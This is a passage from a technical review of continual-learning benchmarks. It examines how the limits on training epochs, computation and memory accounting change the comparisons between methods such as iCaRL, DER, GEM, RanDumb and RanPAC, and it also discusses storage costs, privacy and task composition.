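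The reference accuracy for one epoch of joint training also depends on the training recipe. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure from earlier work of 74.2% on CIFAR-10, 17 points above the result of Buzzega and colleagues. Using that figure with the same offline result would reduce the underfitting part from 35 points to 18. Part of what looks like a limit of single-pass learning may therefore come from the choice of learning rate, batch size or network. Separating forgetting from underfitting fairly requires all three accuracies from the same setup.

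Li and colleagues do not report single-pass joint training, so their scores cannot be split in this way. Using a reference score from another paper doesn't work either, because Prabhu and Sinha's table gives 33.0% for one epoch of joint training on CIFAR-100, but OCM scored 41.20% in Li and colleagues' single-pass runs.

The objection changes the explanation for a low score more than its practical meaning. A system that sees each image once and makes one update per batch will perform badly whether it forgot the classes or never learned them, so the collapse that Li and colleagues found is still a warning about such a system. They attribute it mainly to underfitting, which stronger protection against forgetting would do little to fix. The network needs to learn faster, which it could do by starting from pretrained features or by making more updates on each batch.

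### More epochs do not help every method

If underfitting were the only effect of a short training run, every method would improve with more epochs until its accuracy levelled off. *A continual learning survey* tests this on TinyImageNet, split into ten tasks of 20 classes, with the task label available at test time. The table gives the average accuracy after the last task for GEM and iCaRL with 4,500 stored images, with forgetting in parentheses. From 20 epochs on, the epoch count is a maximum, because training stopped after ten epochs without improvement.

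| Epochs | GEM | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.05 (4.04) | 41.18 (−1.02) |
| 5 | 42.05 (6.40) | 46.97 (−1.95) |
| 10 | 38.09 (10.05) | 46.82 (−1.78) |
| 20 | 40.54 (9.08) | 47.44 (−1.23) |
| 70 | 25.83 (14.67) | 47.27 (−1.11) |

iCaRL gained about six points between one epoch and five and then levelled off. Its negative forgetting means that accuracy on earlier tasks rose slightly as training went on. GEM was best at five epochs and lost 16 points by 70, while its forgetting more than doubled. With 9,000 stored images, GEM was again best at five epochs, at 43.85%, although its results at higher numbers jumped around, from 29.11% at 30 epochs to 40.65% at 70.

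GEM is designed for a single pass over the data. A benchmark that fixed training at 70 epochs would have put it 21 points behind iCaRL, compared with five points at the epoch count that suits it. Offline training can therefore understate a method's performance as well as overstate it. For this reason, the survey's other experiments train GEM for five epochs and the other methods for up to 70.

iCaRL's cost from a single epoch is also far smaller here than the 44 points in the comparison based on Li and colleagues' results. Known task labels make this an easier test. In addition, the survey's replay methods normally continue from a network already trained on the first task, which would give a one-epoch learner some useful features to start from.

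### Ten epochs compared with ten updates per batch

A network trained for one epoch instead of many sees each image fewer times, and it cannot return to an image after training on the rest of the task. *New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) separates these two changes by comparing ten epochs over each task with a single pass in which the network makes ten updates on each batch before discarding it. Both schedules use every image ten times.

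Learning accuracy is the accuracy on each task immediately after the network has trained on it. Even with ten updates per batch, the single pass gave lower learning accuracy and less forgetting than ten epochs. Final accuracy differed little in the clearest comparison, on CORe50, a dataset of household objects filmed in different conditions. It was 51.70% with ten updates per batch and 53.68% with ten epochs.

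The test continues an analysis of ER-Ring, a replay method that stores an equal number of images for each class. In the main single-pass experiments by Jung and colleagues, ER-Ring scored 45.11% on CORe50. If the two experiments used the same settings, ten updates per batch, without storing the task, achieved about three quarters of the gain from ten epochs.

Extra updates on the same batch can also increase forgetting enough to lower final accuracy. In the main experiments, on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks of five classes and known task labels, ER-Ring had a learning accuracy of 63.20%, forgetting of 5.16 points and a final accuracy of 61.32%. With ten updates per batch, learning accuracy rose to 71.62%, but forgetting rose to 13.40 points and final accuracy fell to 58.93%. A likely reason is that consecutive updates overfit the few images in the batch, whereas training for several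 epochs spreads the repeats across the whole task.

An engineer who can't store the stream can still update the model several times on each batch. A single-pass test that allows only one update per batch will therefore overstate how much performance some methods lose without offline access.

### Random features against features learned in one pass

A network that underfits might still learn something useful about images in general. Prabhu and colleagues tested this with RanDumb, a method that replaces the learned features with random ones.

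1. Before training, draw random vectors $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_D$ and never change them.
2. Turn the pixels $x$ of each image into a long list of features, $\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\cos(\omega_1^\top x), \sin(\omega_1^\top x), \dots, \cos(\omega_D^\top x), \sin(\omega_D^\top x)\right]$. The list has 25,000 numbers.
3. As each image arrives, update the mean feature list $\mu_c$ of its class $c$ and a matrix $S$, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary together.
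4. Give a test image the class with the smallest distance $(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$.

RanDumb sees one image at a time, together with a mirrored copy, and keeps no images. Its class means and covariance matrix are running averages, so the order of the data does not affect them. It therefore loses no accuracy from learning sequentially, and it gets the same score however a benchmark divides the classes into tasks. Any shortfall in its accuracy comes from not learning features.

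Prabhu and colleagues compared it with published single-pass results for replay methods, including DVC and SS-IL, whose networks learn their features from scratch. GDumb trains only on its stored images. The table gives last accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks, 100 stored images | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, 1,000 stored images | TinyImageNet, 100 tasks, 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
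| ER | 19.4 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| iCaRL | 31.0 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| DER++ | 31.5 | 21.4 | 5.1 |
| DVC | 35.2 | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| SS-IL | – | 26.0 | 9.6 |
| GDumb | 23.3 | 18.1 | 12.6 |
| RanDumb (no stored images) | 55.6 | 28.6 | 11.6 |

Methods that learn by comparing heavily altered copies of images came closer to RanDumb than the others did. The best of them, OnPro, scored 57.8% on CIFAR-10 with 100 stored images, slightly above RanDumb, but fell below it on CIFAR-100, scoring 22.7% with 500 stored images. Among the other methods, only GDumb beat RanDumb, and only on TinyImageNet. RanDumb also beat most methods in a separate test with one class per task.

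These results suggest that the networks' features were worse than random, but they don't show that one pass is too short to learn useful ones. Joint training for one epoch on shuffled data reached 74.2% on CIFAR-10 and 33.0% on CIFAR-100, both above RanDumb. Much of that benefit disappears when the classes arrive in sequence and the buffer is small, and training for many epochs does not restore it for methods that store no images. In an offline test on ten-task CIFAR-100, the best of four such methods reached 24.6%, while RanDumb reached 28.6% in a single pass.

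On CIFAR-100, one-epoch joint training beats random features by only 4.4 points, which leaves little room to detect whether a continual learning method learns better features. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks may be too restrictive for studying how networks learn features. This supports the objection by Buzzega and colleagues on different grounds.

RanDumb is a weak model to deploy, since it gets more than 70% of CIFAR-100 test images wrong. Comparing it with a method such as ER changes the classifier as well as the features, so the random features don't account for all of RanDumb's lead. It also uses a lot of memory. The matrix $S$ has 25,000 × 25,000 entries, which take up about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each, while all the training images of CIFAR-100 take up about 150 megabytes.

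### A stream that does not wait

A single-pass rule limits access to data but not the amount of computation. A method may update three copies of the network for every batch, or search its whole buffer for the most useful images, and the benchmark still holds the next batch until it has finished, whereas in a real stream new data keep arriving during training.

*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that checks tweets for misinformation while it learns from them. At 350,000 tweets a minute, a method that runs ten times slower than the stream needs ten minutes to train on one minute of tweets. By then, an outdated version of the model has had to label about 3.1 million more.

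They built a test around this delay. Let $k$ be the time a method needs for one update relative to the time between batches, so that a method with $k = 1$ finishes each update just before the next batch arrives. At every step $t$, the test does the following.

1. The stream delivers a batch of images, and the latest finished version of the network labels them.
2. The stream reveals the correct labels, and the test scores the answers.
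3. If $t - 1$ is a multiple of $k$, the network finishes its current update and starts a new one on the latest batch. Otherwise it is still busy, and the batch goes by without training.

A method with $k = 3$ therefore trains on one batch in three and predicts with weights up to two steps out of date. Ghunaim and colleagues set $k = 1$ for ER and estimated how much computation other methods need by counting arithmetic operations.

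Their dataset, CLOC, has 39 million time-stamped photos, and the network must identify which of 712 places each photo comes from. They used the first 5% of the stream to choose settings. At each step, the network, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained on 128 new images and 128 from a buffer of up to 40,000. The table gives each method's average online accuracy in per cent.

| Method | What it adds to replay | Relative cost $k$ | Share of batches used for training | Online accuracy |
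|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | nothing | 1 | 100% | 20.27 |
| ER-ACE | a different error function for new images | 1 | 100% | 19.42 |
| LwF | distillation | 4/3 | 75% | 18.69 |
| RWalk | a penalty on weight changes | 2 | 50% | 16.07 |
| PoLRS | three copies of the network to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 33% | 13.59 |
| MIR | a search for the stored images most at risk of forgetting | 5/2 | 40% | 11.89 |
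| GSS | a search for a diverse set of images to store | 6 | 17% | 9.10 |

Plain replay was the most accurate method. Accuracy fell as methods needed more computation, except that PoLRS beat MIR, which needs less. The ranking was the same with buffers of 10,000 and 20,000 images. PoLRS was developed for CLOC, but it was less accurate than LwF, a much older method.

The slow methods may have done worse simply because they trained on fewer images. To check this, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed ER down to match each competitor and let it make extra updates on the batches it did use. ER still beat the slow methods, by up to 3.5 points. Training on fewer images therefore explains only part of their deficit.

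They then slowed the stream until each method could train on every batch. RWalk now beat ordinary ER, but ER used only half as much computation. When ER used the other half for extra updates, it beat RWalk by a wide margin. With matched computation, ER also led GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5.

The digit experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can have high online accuracy while forgetting nearly everything. The CLOC results therefore show which methods adapt fastest to new photos, but are weaker evidence of which methods remember old ones. Each method's compute use is also estimated by counting operations, and some methods would run faster on parallel hardware than these counts suggest. However, giving one method extra hardware without giving ER the same would again make the compute budgets unequal.

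### Fixed computation with every image stored

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argued that storage costs far less than training. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, they therefore let every method keep all the images it had seen, but limited computation to a fixed number of updates per step.

Their main dataset, ImageNet2K, starts with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes already in storage. The stream then adds 1,000 more classes in 20 steps of 60,000 images, either a group of classes at a time or in random order. At each step, the network makes 400 updates with batches of 1,500, so it processes 600,000 images. By step five, the store holds 1.5 million images, and the 400 updates cover 0.4 of an epoch. They also used CGLM, a set of landmark photos in the order people uploaded them, with 29,000 new photos and 100 updates per step. All main runs used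 a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet.

The baseline trains on an equal number of stored images from each class, with no protection against forgetting. The other methods had the same limit on total computation, so their extra work left them with fewer updates. Distillation runs each image through a second network, so it got 267 updates per step on ImageNet2K instead of 400. Methods that search for the most useful stored images got 200.

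None of the methods consistently beat the baseline. The table compares the baseline with the strongest form of distillation by accuracy in per cent, averaged over all steps.

| Stream | Balanced replay | Best distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet2K, random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet2K, new classes in groups | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| CGLM, upload order | 35.7 | 26.4 |

The computational budget mattered most on CGLM. With 40 updates per step, distillation finished 11.41 points behind the baseline, and with 400 the gap shrank to 3.85. A researcher who allowed enough computation would find the two nearly equal and might conclude that distillation does no harm. The baseline also stayed ahead when Prabhu and colleagues split the CGLM stream into 50 or 200 steps with the same total budget.

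Compute-heavy methods for selecting images did worse than drawing them at random. Training only on the newest images made the network forget the original ImageNet classes completely, even though the full history was in storage. Among the bias-correcting methods, BiC came fairly close to the baseline and WA did poorly. In the single-pass results that the random-features study reuses, BiC beat plain replay on CIFAR-100, 21.2% to 15.7%. Its advantage probably disappears here because a balanced sample from complete storage removes most of the bias that BiC corrects.

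The design also favours replay because distillation helps most when a method can't keep old images, and here methods could keep all of them. The result is strong evidence about systems with cheap storage and limited computing time, but it doesn't show which method suits a system that has to delete its data. The budget is set in updates instead of measured time, so it leaves out the time needed to load images from a very large store.

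Prabhu and colleagues also tried training only the classifier, the network's last layer. Each update takes less compute, so they allowed three times as many. On CGLM, with a network pretrained on ImageNet, this finished 23.73 points behind training the whole network. With a stronger network, pretrained on ImageNet and a billion Instagram images, the gap fell to 9.45 points. Training only the stronger network's classifier also beat training all of the weaker network, by 8.08 points on average over the stream.

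## Memory that is counted and memory that is not

The fixed-computation experiments let every method keep every image. Most benchmarks allow very few, typically 2,000 for CIFAR-100, or 4% of its training images. This limit applies only to images, so a method that stores none can still keep ten copies of its network, and a method can start from a network larger than the whole dataset.

### What methods keep between tasks

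iCaRL, BiC, WA and ER-ACE keep images and their labels. A benchmark can fix the number of images per class, so that the buffer grows with every task, or fix the total, so that each class's share shrinks. Zhou and colleagues use a fixed total, because a buffer that keeps growing doesn't suit a system that runs for a long time. With 2,000 images on ten-task CIFAR-100, each class has 200 stored images after the first task and 20 after the last.

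GPM keeps features instead of images. It stores a square matrix for each layer of its network, marking the directions that earlier tasks used. Such a summary helps with privacy but loses detail, and Li and colleagues expect the loss to build up over many tasks.

Other methods keep old models. EWC keeps the old weights and an importance estimate for each, and iCaRL, BiC and WA keep the previous network for distillation. Some methods add parameters as they learn. MoE-Adapter4CL adds small modules, while DER adds a whole network for each task and keeps all of them. L2P stores only its prompts.

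Li and colleagues count five kinds of storage: images, features, models, parameters and prompts. They don't include the pretrained network, although L2P can't label images without it.

### Converting weights into images

Bytes give all of these a common unit. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of one byte each, or 3,072 bytes. A network weight usually takes four bytes. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* takes its name from the conversion for ResNet32, the small network that most from-scratch methods use on CIFAR-100:

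$$\frac{463{,}504 \times 4}{3 \times 32 \times 32} = \frac{1{,}854{,}016}{3{,}072} \approx 603.$$

One saved ResNet32 takes as much memory as 603 CIFAR-100 images. EWC stores two numbers for every weight, equivalent to about 1,207 images, yet its memory use is recorded as zero in benchmarks that count only stored images. ImageNet photographs are much larger, so *A Model or 603 Exemplars* equates the bigger ResNet18 with only 297 of them.

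The table applies the same conversion to other things that methods store. The sizes come from the byte counts that Li and colleagues publish, except those for the old ResNet32 and the pretrained network.

| What the method keeps | Example | Size in MB | Equivalent in CIFAR images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | iCaRL's buffer | 6.14 | 2,000 |
| Features | GPM's matrices | 23.36 | 7,603 |
| An old model | one ResNet32 | 1.85 | 603 |
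| Added parameters | MoE-Adapter4CL's modules | 16.42 | 5,344 |
| Prompts | L2P's prompts | 0.18 | 60 |
| Pretrained network | ViT-B/16, used by L2P and RanPAC | 343 | about 111,600 |

GPM stores no images, but its matrices take up as much space as 15% of the CIFAR-100 training set. The pretrained network takes up more than twice as much space as the whole training set.

The conversion rate between weights and images depends on how a system stores each. At two bytes per weight, a ResNet32 takes up as much memory as about 300 images instead of 603. Compressing the images raises that number, because more of them fit in the same memory.

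*Forget About It* (2025) turns the comparison into a rule. Its method, SFA, keeps one reference copy of the network and no images. If the network has $P$ weights of $b_w$ bytes each, and a replay buffer $M$ takes $D(M)$ bytes, then SFA needs less extra storage than replay whenever

$$D(M) > P\,b_w.$$

One saved copy of a ResNet32 takes about as much memory as 603 CIFAR images. A copy of ViT-B/16 takes as much as 111,600, so keeping all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 would take less memory than keeping one old copy of the network. Saving models instead of data therefore makes sense for small networks and large images, but very little sense for large networks and small images. This comparison leaves out the optimizer's working variables and the intermediate results of training, which would also have to fit in a small device's memory.

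A full count for one method has several parts. Li and colleagues count iCaRL as 2,000 images and two networks, the one in use and the old one it learns from:

$$2{,}000 \times 3{,}072 + 2 \times 472{,}756 \times 4 = 9{,}926{,}048 \text{ bytes}.$$

The images account for 62% of the total. A benchmark that limits only the buffer would miss the other 38%.

### Giving every method the same memory

After learning CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, DER has ten networks, while iCaRL classifies images with one. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* gave iCaRL as much extra memory for stored images as DER uses for its old networks, which raised iCaRL's average accuracy from 62% to 70%.

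Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with more methods. They set the memory budget to what DER uses, which is ten networks and 2,000 images, or 23.5 MB (counting a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes). A method that keeps only one network can use the memory of the other nine to store 5,431 more images, for a buffer of 7,431. The table gives last accuracy in per cent, first with the usual 2,000 images and then with equal memory.

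| Method | Usual comparison | Stored images at equal memory | Equal memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 58.49 | 3,312 | 61.98 |
| DER | 58.59 | 2,000 | 60.26 |
| BiC | 50.79 | 7,431 | 59.60 |
| FOSTER | 53.21 | 7,431 | 59.39 |
| WA | 52.30 | 7,431 | 59.26 |
| iCaRL | 49.52 | 7,431 | 58.52 |
| Plain replay | 41.01 | 7,431 | 55.61 |
| GEM | 23.03 | 7,431 | 10.72 |

When the methods are given equal memory, DER's lead over iCaRL shrinks from 9.07 points to 1.74, and its lead over plain replay shrinks from 17.58 to 4.65. Most of DER's apparent advantage in resisting forgetting therefore came from extra memory.

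Even the remaining 1.74 points may be variation between runs. DER has the same ten networks and the same 2,000 images in both comparisons, so its score should not have changed, but it rose by 1.67 points. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the rise. If two runs of the same setup can differ by that much, the equal-memory results don't show whether DER performs differently from iCaRL, BiC, WA or FOSTER.

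MEMO stays ahead because it divides its memory differently. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* compared the ten networks that DER had trained and found that their early layers were nearly alike, while the late layers differed from task to task, so storing ten copies of the early layers is mostly wasteful. MEMO shares one set of early layers, adds only a new final block for each task, and uses the saved memory to store 1,312 more images. The design is sensible, but MEMO fell behind older methods in Cha and Cho's tests.

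More memory doesn't help a method that can't use it well. GEM lost more than half its accuracy when its buffer grew, and it is the only method in the table that did worse.

The equal budget still leaves out some memory. Zhou and colleagues count one network for iCaRL, although it also needs the previous network during training. If they counted that copy, as Li and colleagues do, iCaRL's buffer would hold 603 fewer images. FOSTER doubles the size of its network, according to *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025), but the survey counts only one network of 0.46 million weights. This extra memory matters if the system trains on a phone, but not if a company trains it on a server and sends only the finished network to phones.

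Equal memory does not mean equal computation either. In the last task, iCaRL with 7,431 stored images trains on 12,431 images per epoch instead of 7,000. Over 170 epochs with batches of 128, that is 16,660 updates instead of 9,350. DER makes fewer updates but runs every image through all ten networks.

### Accuracy across a range of budgets

The 23.5 MB budget suits DER because it matches DER's own memory use. The results differ greatly with less memory. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* varied the budget from 7.6 MB, enough for one ResNet32 and 2,000 images, up to DER's 23.5 MB. Methods with a single network stored more images as the budget rose. DER and MEMO can't fit a full-sized network for each task into a small budget, so they used smaller networks.

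One of its measures divides a method's average accuracy by its memory in MB, at each end of the range. Multiplying back gives the accuracies themselves, in per cent:

| Method | Average accuracy at 7.6 MB | Average accuracy at 23.5 MB |
|---|---|---|
| WA | 65 | 69 |
| iCaRL | 63 | 71 |
| Plain replay | 59 | 70 |
| MEMO | 55 | 72 |
| DER | 54 | 70 |

At the small budget, DER is 11 points behind WA and does worse than plain replay. At the large budget, all five are within about three points of each other. Saving models helps only when memory is ample, and on CIFAR-100 it helps rather little even then. The same experiments also tested whether a method with one network should use extra memory for images or for a bigger network. At 23.5 MB, adding images hardly helped any more, and a bigger network was the better use of memory. At 12.4 MB there was no consistent rule.

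To summarise a whole curve, *A Model or 603 Exemplars* proposes the area under it. If $A(m)$ is the accuracy with $m$ megabytes, and the budgets run from $m_s$ to $m_e$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_{m_s}^{m_e} A(m)\,dm.$$

Dividing the area by the width of the range, 15.9 MB, gives the mean accuracy over all budgets. For last accuracy on CIFAR-100, the survey by Zhou and colleagues reports areas of 9.03 for MEMO and FOSTER, 8.95 for DER, 8.92 for WA, 8.64 for iCaRL and 8.02 for plain replay, which correspond to means between 57% and 50%. With average accuracy instead, iCaRL is slightly ahead of DER, at 10.81 against 10.74. The model-saving methods do much better on a 100-class version of ImageNet where half the classes arrive in the first task, with 654.6 for MEMO and 639.1 for DER, against 581.7 for WA and 527.5 for iCaRL. The larger images explain part of this, because a saved network there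 takes up only as much memory as 297 images.

The area under the curve is useful for comparing methods in general, but it doesn't show which method is best for a particular memory budget. FOSTER and MEMO have the same area for last accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a phone maker with 8 MB to spare would still have to look at the curves to choose between them.

### The equal-budget experiment by Li and colleagues

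Li and colleagues extended the idea to methods that use pretrained models. They defined the budget as all the memory a method needs beyond its backbone, the main network that turns images into features. They tested methods at several budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet-R. Methods that can't use more memory appear as single points.

Among the from-scratch methods, accuracy depended largely on memory. iCaRL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.44% with 100 MB. WA reached only 82.28% with nearly 100 MB, while EWC and LwF used little memory and had the lowest accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that replay works by brute force and doesn't scale.

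CIFAR-10 is too small to support much of a conclusion about scaling. Its 50,000 training images take up 153.6 MB, so a 100 MB buffer can hold about 32,500 of them, or 65%, while a 4 MB buffer can hold at most 1,300. A learner that keeps two thirds of all past images and also has the current task's images is close to joint training. At the top of its curve, iCaRL reaches 91.44%, about the same as the 92.20% Buzzega and colleagues got from joint training on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, although with a different network. That part of the curve therefore shows iCaRL's performance when there is hardly any forgetting left to prevent.

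The number of epochs in these runs isn't stated, but the runs almost certainly made many passes over each task, because iCaRL's 91% is far above the 74.2% that the random-features study lists for one epoch of joint training on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues thus lift one assumption at a time and do not test a method limited to both a single pass and a fixed number of megabytes of memory.

More memory made little difference for pretrained-model methods. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.59% accuracy with 16.0 MB, and CODA-Prompt reached 83.78% with 15.7 MB. On TinyImageNet, RanPAC gained only 1.22 points when its memory grew from 16 MB to 439 MB. The extra memory probably went into a wider random layer, because RanPAC stores a square matrix of how its random features vary together, and with 10,000 features that matrix alone would take 400 MB.

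### The network outside the budget

The 16 MB figure for RanPAC doesn't include the ViT-B/16 network it runs on. Zhou and colleagues count 85.7 million weights, or 343 MB, for L2P, which uses the same kind of network. The next table includes the network's memory.

| Method | Memory beyond the network in use, MB | Network in use, MB | Total, MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 0.49 | 343 | 343 |
| RanPAC | 16.0 | 343 | 359 |
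| GPM | 23.4 | 26.8 | 50.2 |
| iCaRL, 2,000 images | 8.0 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| All CIFAR-100 training images, one ResNet32 | 153.6 | 1.9 | 155.5 |

With the network included, RanPAC needs more than twice as much memory as a system that keeps every image. That system would still be less accurate. In the experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues, joint training on all 100 classes reached 68.6%, about 22 points below RanPAC, so even storing every CIFAR image would not let so small a network catch up. RanPAC's higher accuracy comes from pretraining and has little to do with low memory use.

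Li and colleagues leave the backbone out of the memory count because methods use backbones of different sizes, which they say would make comparing totals unfair. Leaving it out is reasonable when the methods all share one backbone, as L2P and RanPAC do, because the backbone adds the same amount to each total. It is also reasonable for a phone that already stores the network for another purpose. But when iCaRL is compared with RanPAC on a device that stores neither method's backbone, the backbone takes up most of the memory.

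Their own count isn't consistent on this point either. The main text excludes the backbone for every method. In the appendix, the definition of total memory includes it, and the worked examples include it for iCaRL and GPM but not for L2P and MoE-Adapter4CL. L2P's 0.49 MB there equals its prompts plus a classifier for 100 classes, and nothing else:

$$46{,}080 \times 4 + (768 \times 100 + 100) \times 4 = 491{,}920 \text{ bytes}.$$

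In the main text, however, L2P uses over 440 MB on every dataset. Li and colleagues' central finding about pretrained models depends on that figure, because they point out that CODA-Prompt gets better results with less than 4% as much memory. Adding the pretrained network to the prompts gives only about 343 MB, so it doesn't explain the figure. If L2P needs 0.49 MB, it uses less memory than any other method in the comparison. RanPAC's results still support the claim that more memory doesn't guarantee better accuracy, but the case against L2P is unreliable until someone explains the gap between 0.49 MB and 440 MB.

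The uncertainty matters even more for accuracy per megabyte, the measure that Li and colleagues recommend. L2P's reproduced accuracy of 82.85% gives 169 points per MB if its memory is counted as 0.49 MB, but 0.24 if the backbone is included. The ratio also favours the smallest system regardless of how well it works. On TinyImageNet, RanPAC scores about 27 times higher at 16 MB than at 439 MB, although it is less accurate at 16 MB.

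A single total in megabytes also combines kinds of memory that a machine uses differently. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) separates three budgets: storage for retained data, model capacity for learned weights, and computation. They affect one another, but a system can't always trade one for another. Replaying stored data more often uses more computation but no more storage. Stored images can stay on disk until they are needed for training, whereas the network's weights have to be in working memory for every prediction.

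### What published papers restrict

Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, examined which resources researchers limit. They searched the titles at four major conferences in 2022 and 2023 for words such as "incremental" and "forgetting", then randomly selected up to 20 papers from each conference, for a total of 77. All but three limited the number of stored examples, and most stored none. The exceptions were a paper on reinforcement learning, one on document retrieval, and the study with fixed computation and complete storage. More than half of the 77 papers did not mention how much computation their methods needed.

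Nearly all the papers restrict the number of stored examples, so when Li and colleagues describe memory as unregulated, they mean everything else a method keeps. Verwimp and colleagues recorded this other memory too. In several papers, the method stores no examples but keeps copies of old models, networks that generate imitation images, or matrices of gradient directions. Because the field strictly limits stored examples but usually not other memory, researchers have a reason to move what a method remembers out of the buffer and into the weights.

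A benchmark can therefore overstate the performance of a method whose extra networks are not counted as memory. It can also understate the performance of plain replay for users who can store more than 2,000 small images, as almost anyone with a hard disk can.

### The argument that storage is cheap

In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) argue against limiting stored images for most commercial systems. They estimate that storing CLOC, the stream of 39 million photos in the real-time tests, cost $350 million in 1987, $1,250 in 2007 and $83 in 2017. Training with plain replay on the same stream costs over $2,000 on a rented server. Verwimp and colleagues cite a similar calculation for ImageNet, where a month of storage costs 66 cents and one training run costs $500, as much as 63 years of storage. In 2025, Cho and colleagues made the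 same point with cloud prices. A machine with eight A100 graphics processors costs over $30 an hour, while a terabyte of storage costs less than $25 a month. At that rate, storing the whole CIFAR-100 training set costs less than half a cent a month.

To see what a system could do if it stored all its data, Prabhu and colleagues built a four-step method that never updates its network.

1. A frozen network, pretrained on ImageNet, turns the incoming photo into a list of 256 numbers.
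2. A fast approximate search finds the stored photos with the most similar lists.
3. The system predicts the most common label among them.
4. When the correct label arrives, the system stores the new list and its label.

The method can learn from a single example, and it doesn't forget, because nothing overwrites the stored lists. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with replay, LwF, ER-ACE and other methods that update the whole network. All of them could use every past image but had only as much computation as plain replay needs for one update per batch. On CLOC, the stored-list method was 5 points better at labelling new photos as they arrived and about 20 points better on a test of earlier knowledge. On a set of 580,000 landmark photos, the leads were 35 and 20 points.

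Storing all the data hardly helped the older methods. They did about as well as in the tests by Ghunaim and colleagues, where the buffer held at most 40,000 images. With so little computation, a network can't revisit most of what it has stored.

The cost estimates also depend on what the system stores. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that a video camera running at 30 frames per second would fill about 900 GB a year, which costs around $20. That is roughly one kilobyte per frame, enough for the list of 256 numbers but not for the picture. A system that stores only the lists can't train a better network on them later, and if the frozen network is a poor fit for the new images, the lists will represent those images poorly.

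Cho and colleagues tested replay with a large buffer but without full retraining. On ten-task CIFAR-100, they increased the number of stored images per class from the usual 20. With about 200 or more per class (200 is 40% of the training data), forgetting fell sharply, and plain replay beat more complicated methods, including DER, FOSTER and MEMO, while using much less training compute. This agrees with the equal-memory results, in which plain replay gained 14.6 points from a larger buffer.

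A larger buffer also makes the network worse at learning new classes. In the last of the ten tasks, the 5,000 new images make up 74% of the training data if the buffer holds 20 images per class (1,800 in total), 22% if it holds 200 per class, and 10% if it holds all earlier data. Cho and colleagues argue that when the share of new images is small, the network's weights barely change. Training error fell properly again when they reset the weights before each task, but this loses much of the saving in computation that continual learning promises. Their own method resets only the weights that the new task uses least, and averages the weights over the course of training. It matched or beat the strongest competitors with a quarter to a third of the training computation.

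Training time also rises with the size of the buffer, because each epoch includes every stored image. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) gives this as a reason to keep the buffer small. It also treats the burden of maintaining all past data as an obstacle for its models, which predict how nearby vehicles will move and need fast updates. But a system can store everything without slowing training if it trains on a fixed number of examples drawn from the store, as the fixed-computation experiments did.

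### Small devices, privacy and deletion

Storage prices matter little for a device that has to learn on its own hardware. Of the five practical problems that Verwimp and colleagues describe as calling for continual learning, only on-device learning usually has tight limits on both memory and computation. A larger chip would not remove the limit. On very small devices, reading and writing memory can use up to 99% of the energy, so each replay of a buffer drains the battery. A method's 16 MB of extra memory may matter on such a device, but a 343 MB backbone matters much more. Benchmarks that don't count the backbone's memory are therefore least informative in the setting that best justifies a strict memory limit.

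Privacy requirements can rule out storing data even when it would take up little memory. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a replay buffer that holds around 100 text examples for each of 15 tasks in only about 3 MB. It still lists storage as a limitation, since some deployments may not be allowed to keep raw examples. Verwimp and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that sent pictures from people's homes back to its manufacturer for labelling. A robot that learned at home and kept no pictures would have avoided this. Comparing methods by megabytes misses the advantage that a method without a buffer has in such cases.

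But deleting the images doesn't make the model private. Prabhu and colleagues and Verwimp and colleagues point out that networks memorise some of their training data, and that people can sometimes recover it from the finished model. The old networks, features and prompts that methods keep in place of images may also carry traces of the people in those images. EWC and LwF satisfy a rule against storing images, but nobody has checked in these benchmarks how much of the images could be recovered from their weights.

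Deletion requests can even favour systems that store more data. European law gives people a right to have their data erased. Verwimp and colleagues note that, until methods for editing a model become reliable, the only sure way to remove someone's influence may be to retrain from scratch without their data. A company that discarded its images after each task would have to collect everyone else's data again or withdraw the model.

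## Tasks made of similar classes compared with mixed tasks

Li and colleagues argue that benchmarks nearly always put related classes in the same task, which gives methods a shortcut that may not exist in real use. In their examples, a household robot has to learn a new plant and new shoes on the same day, and a shop's stock system has to handle smartphones and organic snacks from one delivery.

### How a shared theme could help

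During training, many methods fit one small set of parameters to each task, such as L2P's prompts. Write $a$ for these parameters, $\mathcal{Y}_t$ for the classes of task $t$, and $L_c(a)$ for the error on class $c$. Then

$$\min_a \sum_{c \in \mathcal{Y}_t} L_c(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{c \in \mathcal{Y}_t} \min_a L_c(a).$$

The left side is the lowest error that one shared adaptation can reach, and the right side is the error the method would reach with a separate adaptation for every class. The two sides are equal if the same adaptation suits every class, which is more likely when the classes are all handwritten digits than when they are digits, dogs and shoes. A benchmark with only related classes in each task would hide the extra error caused by sharing.

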